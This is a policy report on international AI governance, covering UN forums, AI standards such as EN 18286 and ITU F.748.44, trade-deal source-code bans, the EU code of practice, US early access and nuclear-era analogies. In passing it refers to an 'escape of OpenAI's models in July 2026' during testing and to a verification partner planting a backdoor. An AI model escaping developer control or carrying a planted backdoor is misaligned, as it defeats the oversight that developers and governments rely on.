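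Duplication is easier to see, but US–China rivalry causes only part of it. In one week of July, Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit, a UN forum on the information society, and the first meeting of a new commission of about 44 political leaders, UN officials and technology executives. The UN and its agencies were involved in all four. A small country's AI officials would have been overstretched that week even without Pax Silica and WAICO.

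The case for small groups is that a few states can start work at once, while 193 rarely agree on anything demanding. The ten-member testing network has run joint tests and written guidance, while the Global Dialogue has so far mainly produced discussion. Chatham House suggests that small coalitions could agree on methods for detecting deepfakes or evaluating models, and that other countries could adopt these methods later. A developer in a poorer country could then prove just once that its product is safe, instead of paying for a separate test in every market.

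But being small did not make WAICO or Pax Silica useful for safety. The testing network made progress because its members chose a narrow technical task and had the staff to do it. Membership also matters, because Washington and Beijing could together restrain most frontier developers. The experts at the July discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much on AI unless the two governments first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents involving models with published weights.

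One of those experts thought the UN should coordinate existing bodies instead of creating new ones. Evaluation methods would be a sensible place to start. The UN could invite the testing network and the Chinese academy to run the same test on the same model and compare their results, without asking either government to join the other's grouping.

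## Technical standards and trade agreements

The testing network and the Chinese academy both offer ways to evaluate AI models, and no company has to use either. That changes if a law, a large customer or a trade treaty refers to a particular test. Technical standards and trade agreements get far less attention than tariffs and summits, but they affect what a government can demand of a foreign AI company.

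### How a voluntary standard gains force

A technical standard is an agreed way to make, describe or test something. Companies can usually ignore a standard, but doing so can become expensive, as in the case of EN 18286, the first European standard for the AI Act.

Article 17 of the Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for designing, checking and documenting their products. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 to turn that requirement into detailed instructions. It covers governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

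According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a standard accurately reflects the law, and a company that follows a listed standard then has a "presumption of conformity". Regulators assume that the company complies with Article 17 unless they find evidence that it does not. A company may use its own procedures instead, but it has to show that they are good enough.

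Customers and lenders can have a similar effect without any law. A hospital might buy only from certified suppliers, and a bank might ask for a certificate before it lends. Philippe Metzger heads the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), one of the main international standards organisations. He told Stokel-Walker (*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026) that international standards give companies access to markets and make them "more bankable".

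Most of the other European standards are still unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from the European AI committee and 35 in development. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment only in May 2026. The committee expects to publish its standard on logging (recording what a system does) at the end of May 2027, about six months before the postponed high-risk duties begin.

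In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional measure to save time, that an AI standard could skip its final vote if national members supported it at the consultation stage. Comments from the consultation are then left for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies may therefore build their procedures around a standard before objections to it have been addressed.

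### Who writes the tests?

ISO and the IEC have a joint AI committee with American and Chinese members. It is best known for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation follows this standard, but the standard does not set a threshold that a model must meet.

Metzger says that consensus has become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world. He is well placed to know, but he cites no standard that rivalry has blocked. There is no shortage of standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and says that companies no longer know which ones to follow.

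The competition is more visible at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. In March 2025 it approved recommendation F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, which means comparing these large, adaptable models on a common set of tests. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) has requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, and allows automated and human grading. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, a broader framework that also covers security followed in December 2025.

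The ITU wants F.748.44 to help companies improve their models and users choose between them, so it is closer to a product comparison than a test for catastrophic risk. None of its six areas covers whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would try to escape human control. The testing institutes' first guidance has similar gaps.

In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its evaluation initiative to turn F.748.44 into a working test system. The initiative's backers call the system global public infrastructure. At the same summit, the ITU set up a Chinese-led group on embodied AI, such as robots. Another new group will work on verifying the identity of AI agents, with support from Huawei and China Mobile as well as the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments.

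Control over a benchmark is valuable because small design choices can change which model wins. Suppose a benchmark combines scores for reasoning and robustness, and model A gets 90 and 60 while model B gets 75 and 80. A wins by 81 to 76.5 if reasoning counts for 70% of the total, but B wins by 78.5 to 69 if robustness does. Both weightings are defensible, and a company that helped choose one would have an advantage whenever a ministry used the benchmark to decide what to buy. The choice of languages and subjects for the questions can also change the result.

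China's strong position at the ITU is due in large part to its effort there. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group, complained at the July summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas the Chinese "have planned it". Western companies that want more influence there could send more engineers.

China's domestic plans are in some tension with its talk of shared infrastructure. SESEC (2026), which follows Chinese standards work for European organisations, reports a presentation that called for domestic suppliers to provide everything from chips to testing and evaluation. Other countries might reasonably ask whether Chinese regulators would accept results from a foreign laboratory that ran the ITU's tests.

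### What the WTO requires

International standards have extra influence because of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which took effect in 1995, long before today's AI. According to *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a course module from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the agreement is meant to keep product rules from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade while leaving governments enough freedom to protect health, national security, consumers and the environment.

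The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* has a few general rules that limit trade barriers while letting governments regulate products. A government must treat imports no worse than similar domestic products. Its requirements must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective", and legitimate objectives include safety and national security. Governments must also consider the risks of not meeting the objective, so a severe danger can justify a stricter rule.

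Suppose a country requires every AI-guided surgical robot to pass a robustness test at one national laboratory. If another country challenged the rule under a trade agreement, the first country could probably keep the test, since a faulty robot could kill a patient. The requirement to use the national laboratory favours a local business, and the country might have to drop it because an accredited laboratory elsewhere could run the same test.

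Governments must also base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. If a safety rule follows such a standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise. A government that adopted the ITU's benchmark for AI products could rely on this presumption if the benchmark qualified as a relevant international standard. A government that wrote a more demanding test should be ready to explain why the ITU's was inadequate.

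The EU could face that question over EN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. Its best answer is probably that the international standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the AI Act protects the public's health, safety and rights.

The treaty covers goods, so it clearly applies to a robot or a medical device. A chatbot that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, which a different WTO agreement covers. Much of frontier AI may therefore fall outside the treaty.

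Governments also use the treaty's committee to notify each other of new rules and question them before they cause a dispute. In 2025, the committee held a session on emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. Azevedo (2025) examines whether these exchanges could reduce the fragmentation of AI rules, with the AI Act as one of its case studies. The exchanges take little effort and do not require the United States and China to agree on anything else, so they are worth keeping even if no government ever brings a legal case.

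### The source-code ban and the American reversal of 2023

Newer trade agreements often include a rule that is more directly relevant to inspecting AI. It bars governments from demanding source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition for selling software. Companies want the rule because a regulator could leak their code to a local competitor.

The United States promoted this ban for years, but in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, it withdrew support for its own proposals on source code and data flows in the WTO e-commerce talks. USTR said that many countries were reconsidering their approach to these subjects and needed "enough policy space" for the debate. Third World Network published a favourable account of the decision, which described it as a way to give Congress room to regulate technology.

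Critics thought the administration was abandoning American companies. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* points out that Congress had backed the old objectives by large majorities, including 385 to 41 in the House. *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023) reports that congressional leaders and industry groups objected immediately.

Here an interest in regulating technology changed American trade policy, though people usually fear the reverse. The talks later produced an E-Commerce Agreement without a source-code ban. It has 67 participants, but other WTO members have blocked it from being added to the organisation's rules. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) quotes the United States as insisting that it is "not a WTO agreement". China, a participant, defended the interim arrangements.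 Switzerland is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*.

The second Trump administration revived the source-code ban in deals with individual countries. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the American technology lobby CCIA, finds the ban in all ten "agreements on reciprocal trade" that Washington had concluded by August 2026. The partners are Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. The ban is older than the current trade conflict, but tariffs gave Washington the leverage to spread it quickly.

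### An accident at a Malaysian port

Suppose an American company sells Malaysia a port crane that an AI model steers, and the crane kills a dock worker. A Malaysian regulator wants to know what went wrong.

The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. A regulator may still demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The regulator must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure. A regulator investigating a fatal accident could therefore demand the code.

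The code may not explain the accident, because a modern AI model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. The regulator would probably also want the training data and the crane's logs. The exception mentions only source code and algorithms, while the ban extends to all "proprietary knowledge", so the company could argue that its weights fall under the ban and outside the exception.

The regulator has two good replies. First, the ban covers only conditions for doing business, and a demand in a single investigation is not obviously such a condition, at least until the regulator threatens to stop further sales. Second, Malaysia's agreement lets the government require access to software in critical infrastructure, as far as necessary to keep that infrastructure working. A major port may well count as critical infrastructure, and "software" is broader than "source code".

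| What the regulator wants | Likely position under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Source code after the accident | Allowed, if the regulator keeps it confidential |
| Weights and training data after the accident | Unclear; the critical-infrastructure exception may help |
| A change to the crane's software | Allowed, if the law behind the order is consistent with the agreement |
| Source code from every supplier before sale | Forbidden in general, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and government purchases |
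| An extra safety certificate for cranes that already meet US standards | Forbidden for American-made cranes |

The port could avoid much of this difficulty by making inspection of the model a term of the purchase. The agreement allows companies to negotiate access to source code in a contract, and the ban does not apply to government procurement.

Frontier AI would be harder to inspect. If a Malaysian company used an American model over the internet, the weights would probably be on a server in another country. A Malaysian regulator might have the legal right to examine them and still need the developer's cooperation.

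The case may also remain hypothetical because Malaysia may have cancelled the agreement. IDN Financials reported that Malaysia did so after the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the agreement was meant to reduce, although CCIA still listed the agreement as concluded in August 2026.

### What else the new deals contain

The table's last row comes from a product-standards clause that may limit safety regulation more than the source-code ban does. Malaysia must admit American goods that comply with applicable US or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". Malaysia should also make it easier to accept American procedures for goods that need no outside certification in the United States. If American law let makers of AI-controlled machinery check their own products, Malaysia would find it hard to require an independent test.

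The clause covers goods, not online services, and its terms vary by country. Bangladesh may require the certificates to come from government or internationally accredited laboratories. Taiwan and Ecuador have to accept American standards only if they are consistent with international ones. El Salvador agreed that a body's standards can count as international regardless of where the body is located or whether it belongs to governments. That helps private American standards organisations, which compete with intergovernmental bodies such as the ITU.

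All ten agreements also forbid discrimination against American digital services or products. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) notes that they do not define "discriminate". A testing rule for the most powerful models would mostly affect American companies, as the EU's platform rules do, even if its only purpose were safety. Malaysia's agreement has a footnote recognising the country's right to regulate in the public interest, but it applies to the discrimination clause and not to the source-code ban.

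Several U.S. trade agreements restrict digital deals with third countries. Malaysia and Cambodia must consult Washington before signing one that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Taiwan could lose its agreement if it signed a digital trade deal with China. These terms might deter a country from joining a Chinese-led digital agreement with useful safety provisions, though no such agreement seems to be on offer.

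Larger partners conceded less. The American frameworks with the EU, Britain and India mainly promise cooperation or further talks on standards. The EU and Canada also continue to write digital trade rules without the United States. They finished negotiating an agreement in October 2026, less than eight months after they began, according to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026).

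### Restraint or filter?

No one has litigated how these digital clauses apply to domestic rules, so the claim that trade law weakens AI safety rests mainly on laws that governments might have written without them. For example, an official in a small ministry may drop a testing requirement after reading that it might breach a trade deal, and nobody outside the ministry will notice.

Companies and exporting governments are right that safety can be an excuse for protectionism. A state could require only foreign developers to submit their weights to a laboratory that also works for a domestic competitor, or it could reserve certification for local firms. Neither practice makes AI safer, and rules against discrimination and needless restrictions would prohibit both. These rules might also make honest regulation easier to defend, because a government accused of protectionism could show that it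 had tested domestic and foreign models in the same way.

The WTO treaty is better than the new American agreements at separating legitimate safety rules from unnecessary trade barriers. It recognises safety as a legitimate aim and considers whether a less restrictive rule would work as well. Independent panels can also hear disputes under the WTO system. Under the Malaysian agreement, a government that thinks the other has broken a promise should hold consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. Washington could therefore decide for itself that a safety test was a trade barrier and respond with a tariff.

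That power is less useful if the rest of the deal is unstable. CFR notes that Congress has no role in these agreements and that the texts allow constant changes and quick termination. Countries that accepted digital clauses in return for lower tariffs have less reason to honour them now that the original tariffs are gone, although Washington can now threaten those countries with Section 301 tariffs.

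The damage to frontier AI safety is probably small for now, because none of the ten partners is home to a leading frontier developer and few are likely to test frontier models themselves soon. The damage would grow if more countries wanted to do their own testing. Washington now seeks early access to models from American developers. If Malaysia demanded the same access as a condition of sale, those developers could tell Washington that Malaysia was breaking its trade agreement.

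## Ways to combine innovation with ethical and safety rules

Trade agreements limit what a government can demand of foreign AI companies, but the government still chooses how to design its own rules. If a rule is predictable and inexpensive to follow, companies have less reason to object to it and rival countries have less to gain by refusing to adopt it. Governments have already tried several such designs, mostly on the assumption that more safety must mean less innovation, but the evidence for that assumption is weaker than either side of the debate tends to admit.

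### What does regulation cost?

The EU's AI Act could be expensive for a small company, according to *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article in The Parliament Magazine arguing that the law is backfiring. It gives the example of a 50-worker firm that makes an AI tool for an industry whose products EU law already regulates. If the tool counts as high-risk, the firm would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first, or €6,400 to €12,000 per worker, and then up to €150,000 a year.

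No firm has paid this cost yet, because the duties for such products now start in August 2028. The cost also depends on what a firm would have done anyway. Medical device makers already test and document their products, so only the additional work is a cost of the AI Act.

An older study, summarised by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, modelled small firms' costs in four scenarios. It used the Commission's 2021 proposal, so its estimates do not apply to the final law. But it usefully distinguishes the cost of meeting a requirement from the cost of proving compliance to a regulator. A government can often reduce the cost of proving compliance without weakening the requirement.

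Live in the Future reports a survey by ACT | The App Association, an industry group, of more than 1,000 technology companies in the EU, Britain and the United States. In it, 58% of developers said regulation had delayed a launch, and more than a third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply. These companies have an interest in blaming regulation, and the percentages don't show whether the delays and changes did any good, for example by removing a feature that leaked customers' data.

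Even if regulation is costly, it may not decide which countries lead in AI. MacCarthy and Propp think deregulation is a less effective part of the American approach than subsidies, tax credits, faster permits and priority access to energy for data centres. Europe could adopt those four measures without changing the AI Act.

The evidence that rules increase trust and adoption is even weaker. Rules could plausibly have this effect, since a hospital that cannot judge a diagnostic tool itself may buy one that a competent outsider has tested. The European Commission says that following its code of practice for AI models will earn developers more trust, but this is a prediction by the code's sponsor. Some distrust has little to do with safety. Participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise identified job losses as the public's main worry about AI in Western countries,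 and safety certification would not address that worry.

Regulation probably hurts small firms most, because they spread the cost of the same paperwork over fewer sales. Nobody has shown that these costs make a country lose the AI race, or that strict rules help it win customers.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new system. A company and a regulator agree on who will use the system, for how long, and what would make them stop. For example, a company might test a hiring tool alongside human recruiters, who still make the hiring decisions, while the regulator checks whether the tool rejects women more often than men.

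Under the AI Act, regulators cannot fine a company for breaking the Act during a supervised trial if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. The company must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, it receives a report that makes it easier to prove compliance. In return, it lets officials see an unfinished product. The regulator must spend staff time on the trial and give up some of its power to punish, and its staff may become too sympathetic to companies they have spent months advising.

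The best-known results are from British finance, where firms attracted more investment after a supervised trial, perhaps only because they were stronger to begin with. Investment is also a poor measure of safety, because a trial could attract investors without detecting dangers.

Regulatory sandboxes suit products with a limited purpose and known users better than they suit frontier models, because testing a frontier model can itself be dangerous, as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed. A national regulator with a few AI specialists is unlikely to contain a model better than its developer could, so sandboxes will probably do more for AI ethics and ordinary product safety than for the safety of frontier models.

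### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns the AI Act's broad duties into specific commitments. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most powerful models. When developers sign, the European Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code, so they have less paperwork and a better idea of what officials will ask. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. In exchange, signatories give up the freedom to choose their own way of complying.

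Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic also signed. By February 2026 there were 29 signatories, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), and the AI Office had set up a group with them to make sure they all apply the code the same way.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Meta refused to sign the EU AI Act's code of practice, citing legal uncertainties and regulatory overreach, while Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow innovation. Companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, rejecting the rest as "overreach". TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the first list of signatories.

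xAI's choice suggests that safety was not the hardest part of the code for companies to accept. Copyright rules can threaten the supply of training data, whereas most leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities. It is only one company, but it is a useful counterexample to the idea that developers will resist any safety commitment a rival has not made.

The number of signatures may also make the code look better than it is, because companies sign more readily when a code requires less of them. Privacy advocates and civil society groups complained that lobbying by American technology firms and European industry had weakened its transparency and copyright provisions.

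A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta has to do so in its own way, and the Commission can fine it if it fails. Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU have the same duties, but the Commission would find it harder to collect a fine from a developer that publishes its model's weights online and has no business in Europe. The code therefore offers the least protection against the cheap Chinese models that are spreading fastest.

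### Early access for the US government

The American framework of June 2026 rests on an executive order from President Trump, not on a comparable law. Officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. The order also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

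These two measures could work well together. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws, the government could use the 30 days to get the worst ones fixed before attackers get the model. But Tanner and colleagues found no stated purpose for the access beyond identifying which models the framework covers.

On paper, both sides give up little under this arrangement, since the developer loses a month at most and the government gives up only the power to forbid a release. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so no developer can be sure that it is free to refuse. The EU code is stricter than the American order, but it is much more predictable, so companies can plan for it.

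Secrecy also makes the safety benefit hard to judge. Foreign governments don't know which models American officials have examined or what the officials found, so they cannot rely on the results.

The US government wants early warning of dangerous models, but it is less willing to accept companies' own ethical rules. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that directs the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A developer that forbids the use of its model for mass surveillance, for example, could lose a large customer.

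### Reporting through the G7 and American states

The G7's reporting framework involves even less work for developers. They answer a common set of questions about how they manage the risks of their models, and the OECD publishes the answers. Answering takes some staff time but does not delay a release. Researchers and customers can then compare companies, and a company that has no answer to a question may decide to fix the problem before responding.

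Participation is voluntary, and the framework does not require an outside check, so a developer could describe an excellent procedure but follow it badly. The May 2026 update added data sources, which may help a little. Efforts are also under way to persuade more companies to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents, so that they would describe the same kind of incident in the same way.

Participants in the July discussion still thought outsiders saw too little of how developers handle risks internally. They suggested separating what a company tells the public from what it tells evaluators. This seems sensible because an evaluator needs to know exactly how someone got past a model's safeguards, and publishing the method would help others do the same.

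California has gone further by putting reporting into law. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, covers four categories of risk, and the state has worked with New York on a shared definition of an AI incident. The two states could do this without waiting for Congress or the G7. Many of the leading American developers are based in California, so a state law there covers more of frontier AI development than most national laws do.

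### UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics

Outside the G7, the most widely supported text is the voluntary *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted on 23 November 2021. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), it commits 194 member states to principles such as human rights, transparency, fairness and human oversight.

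UNESCO runs readiness assessments that help governments identify the laws, skills and institutions they lack and draft a plan. By 2025 it had worked with nearly 60 countries, mainly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, though most of this work was at an early stage. The ITU notes that governments can interpret terms such as "fairness" differently. One might consider a hiring tool fair if it selects men and women at the same rate, while another might require the same error rate for both, so the same tool could meet only one of these standards.

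The United States will leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026 and remains a full member until then, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The reasons in the headline are unrelated to tariffs or chips. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* counts this as the third American withdrawal. The United States was also outside UNESCO in 2021, so the organisation adopted the recommendation without it.

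The withdrawal will probably do little direct damage to the recommendation, which never bound American companies, but it may change who interprets the text. Experts told Axios that the withdrawal would let China gain influence in the UN system, and a country that helps others draft their AI plans can shape how those countries define "fairness" or "oversight".

### The Council of Europe convention

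The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has tried to make similar principles binding through a treaty, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). Governments that join must ensure that people can complain about AI systems that violate their rights and get enough information to contest a decision. They must also require testing before first use "where appropriate" and give an independent body the power to oversee compliance. To encourage innovation, the treaty calls on governments to allow supervised trials much like the EU's sandboxes.

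The convention has large exceptions. A government does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The escape of OpenAI's models might have met that condition if the break-in at Hugging Face exposed people's private data.

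The convention applies in full to public bodies and to companies acting for them, but its terms for other companies are looser. A government may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the looser terms to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. These terms matter a great deal for frontier AI because companies build nearly all the notable models.

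Governments have already made this choice differently. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway will apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, so EU companies will notice little change.

The convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three would have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. The convention would take effect at least three months after the last required ratification.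 If that came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

American ratification looks unlikely. The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, but the Trump administration has since left two other Council of Europe bodies, one on constitutional law and one on corruption. Lee (2026), in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, describes these withdrawals as part of a wider retreat from organisations that the administration considers inefficient or at odds with American policy. Six other countries have signed the convention since the global tariffs of spring 2025, so trade conflict doesn't seem to have stopped countries from signing. However, signing requires little of them, and none of the six has ratified.

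### Accepting another country's tests

A company that sells a product in several countries may have to test it separately for each one. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts tests that approved laboratories carry out in the other. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 1998 for some products, including telecommunications equipment. A European laboratory can test a product against American rules, so neither side has to adopt the other's law.

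This could work for AI even between governments that disagree about acceptable risk. Suppose a model correctly answers 30% of a test's questions about making dangerous pathogens. If one government refuses any model that scores above 25% and another allows scores up to 40%, both can accept the result and make opposite decisions about the model.

The two governments would first need to agree on what to measure and how, including how much effort a laboratory should put into drawing out a model's abilities. The testing network's guidance is a start, but it does not yet cover AI agents. Each government would also need a way to check the other's laboratories and stop accepting results from any that miss something serious. Otherwise companies would take their models to the most lenient laboratory.

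Developers change AI models after release, a difficulty that does not arise with telephones. Several participants in the July discussion therefore wanted continuous assessment. A certificate would have to specify a version of the model and expire after a significant change.

Faveri and colleagues favour making rules consistent enough across countries to help trade and to stop companies from seeking out the weakest regulator. They conclude from other industries that governments should settle definitions and measurements early and use verification to build trust. Their plan for governments takes about five years and leaves cross-border integration until the last two. Google's charitable arm paid for the work, and Google would benefit from fewer duplicate tests, but so would small exporters, who can least afford them.

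The new American trade deals are a quicker but worse way to get test results recognized across borders. Malaysia has promised to admit many American goods without further tests, but it gets no say in how American companies test them. When a country accepts test results under tariff pressure, companies save money, but the country's regulators gain no reason to trust those results.

### Which mechanisms work if a rival stays out?

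| Mechanism | Main cost to those who take part | If a rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Staff time and some secrecy | Still useful, since the company learns how to comply |
| EU code of practice | Specific commitments on safety, copyright and transparency | Still works in the EU, where the rival must obey the AI Act anyway |
| US early access | Up to 30 days | Tolerable unless the rival is only weeks behind |
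| G7 reporting | Staff time and disclosure | Still informative, but the most secretive developers reveal nothing |
| UNESCO recommendation | Very little | Continues, without affecting the rival |
| Council of Europe convention | Legal duties, mainly for public bodies | Would still protect people in the countries that ratify |
| Mutual recognition | Reliance on foreign laboratories | Works among members, while the rival pays for separate tests |

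Most of these mechanisms would still work if a rival refused to join, but several would do so only because they require so little. The EU code is the most demanding one that still works, because the AI Act applies to every developer that wants European customers, so a company cannot gain an advantage in Europe by refusing to sign. Mutual recognition also discourages refusal, though less strongly, because outsiders miss the cheaper access that members get to each other's markets.

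The American framework is more vulnerable to competitive pressure. A 30-day wait is easy to accept for a developer with a six-month lead but much harder for one with a six-week lead, and a developer worried about losing its lead can easily leave a voluntary arrangement. Washington could make the wait compulsory for American companies, but they would still object that Chinese developers release their models without one.

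None of these mechanisms can make a developer hold back a dangerous model everywhere. If a company found the EU's rules too strict, it could keep the model out of Europe and release it elsewhere. That would protect Europeans from a biased hiring tool, because European employers would not be using it, but it would do much less to protect them from a pathogen that someone on another continent had designed with the model's help.

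## Agreements designed to work between rivals

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so only an agreement that includes both countries could make developers everywhere hold back a dangerous model. Each government would want proof that the other was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear weapons, and most proposals for AI borrow from how they handled it.

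### How nuclear rivals cooperated

Some nuclear cooperation required very little trust. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that this worked because both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Hatz adds that more complex nuclear safety technology was harder to share, since engineers had to work closely together and might expose secrets. Similarly, an AI safety method that can be explained in a published paper should be easier for rivals to share than one that requires access to a rival's model.

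Limits on weapons needed inspection. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance, and the treaty did not take effect until 1990. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, which helped the governments agree on how to check compliance with the cap.

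Some limits were easier to check than others. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of land-based missiles, so any found after the deadline was a violation. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory using certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knows in advance how much the others will see. Despite these designs, the United States left the missile treaty in 2019 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021.

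The first attempt at nuclear control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed completely. It would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one study in Hatz's review. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Chinese suspicion that AI safety is a cover for containment resembles the Soviet objection. The United States and China also do not yet agree that AI makes them both vulnerable.

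The comparison with AI fails in other ways. A missile is a large object with one purpose, whereas the same chips can run chatbots, drug research and weapons. Private companies build the frontier models, and a thief could copy one without removing the original. Governments disagree about the danger of AI far more than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty to use trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members may not trade these chemicals with non-members. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose foreign suppliers and customers, and a manufacturer could not escape the rules by moving there. Every UN member state has joined.

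Other conditions probably helped at least as much as the trade ban. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest were developing substitutes they could sell. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, so the damage was hard to deny. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer ones later paid into a fund to cover their costs. So most governments already had reasons to want a deal, and the trade ban stopped the rest from profiting by staying out.

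Frontier AI has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals, because no safer product offers the same military and economic advantages. Customs officers can stop a canister of gas but not a model sent over the internet. The most likely holdouts are the world's two largest economies, which other countries could not easily exclude from trade.

### Safety talks outside the trade negotiations

Thorbecke makes the least demanding proposal for AI, which is to keep chip access and tariff truces out of the safety talks so that an emergency contact could remain in place if a trade deal collapsed. This requires almost no verification, since either side can test the contact by calling it. A rival would have reason to join because a misunderstood AI incident could hurt it too, and because talking commits it to very little.

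The strongest objection to technical channels is that nobody important may pay attention to them. Trade summits gave the US–China talks deadlines, but two technical agencies could meet for years without any. An angry leader could also shut down a technical channel, regardless of its rules.

### Research that gives little away

Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rival countries could do together at acceptable risk. For each of four research areas, they considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or give a rival the chance to do harm.

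| Area | Advances AI in general? | Helps a rival catch up? | Reveals secrets? | Allows sabotage or misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (confirming claims about AI systems) | Mostly unlikely | Little, if limited to facts both sides know | Possibly, about chips or data centre security | A partner could plant a backdoor |
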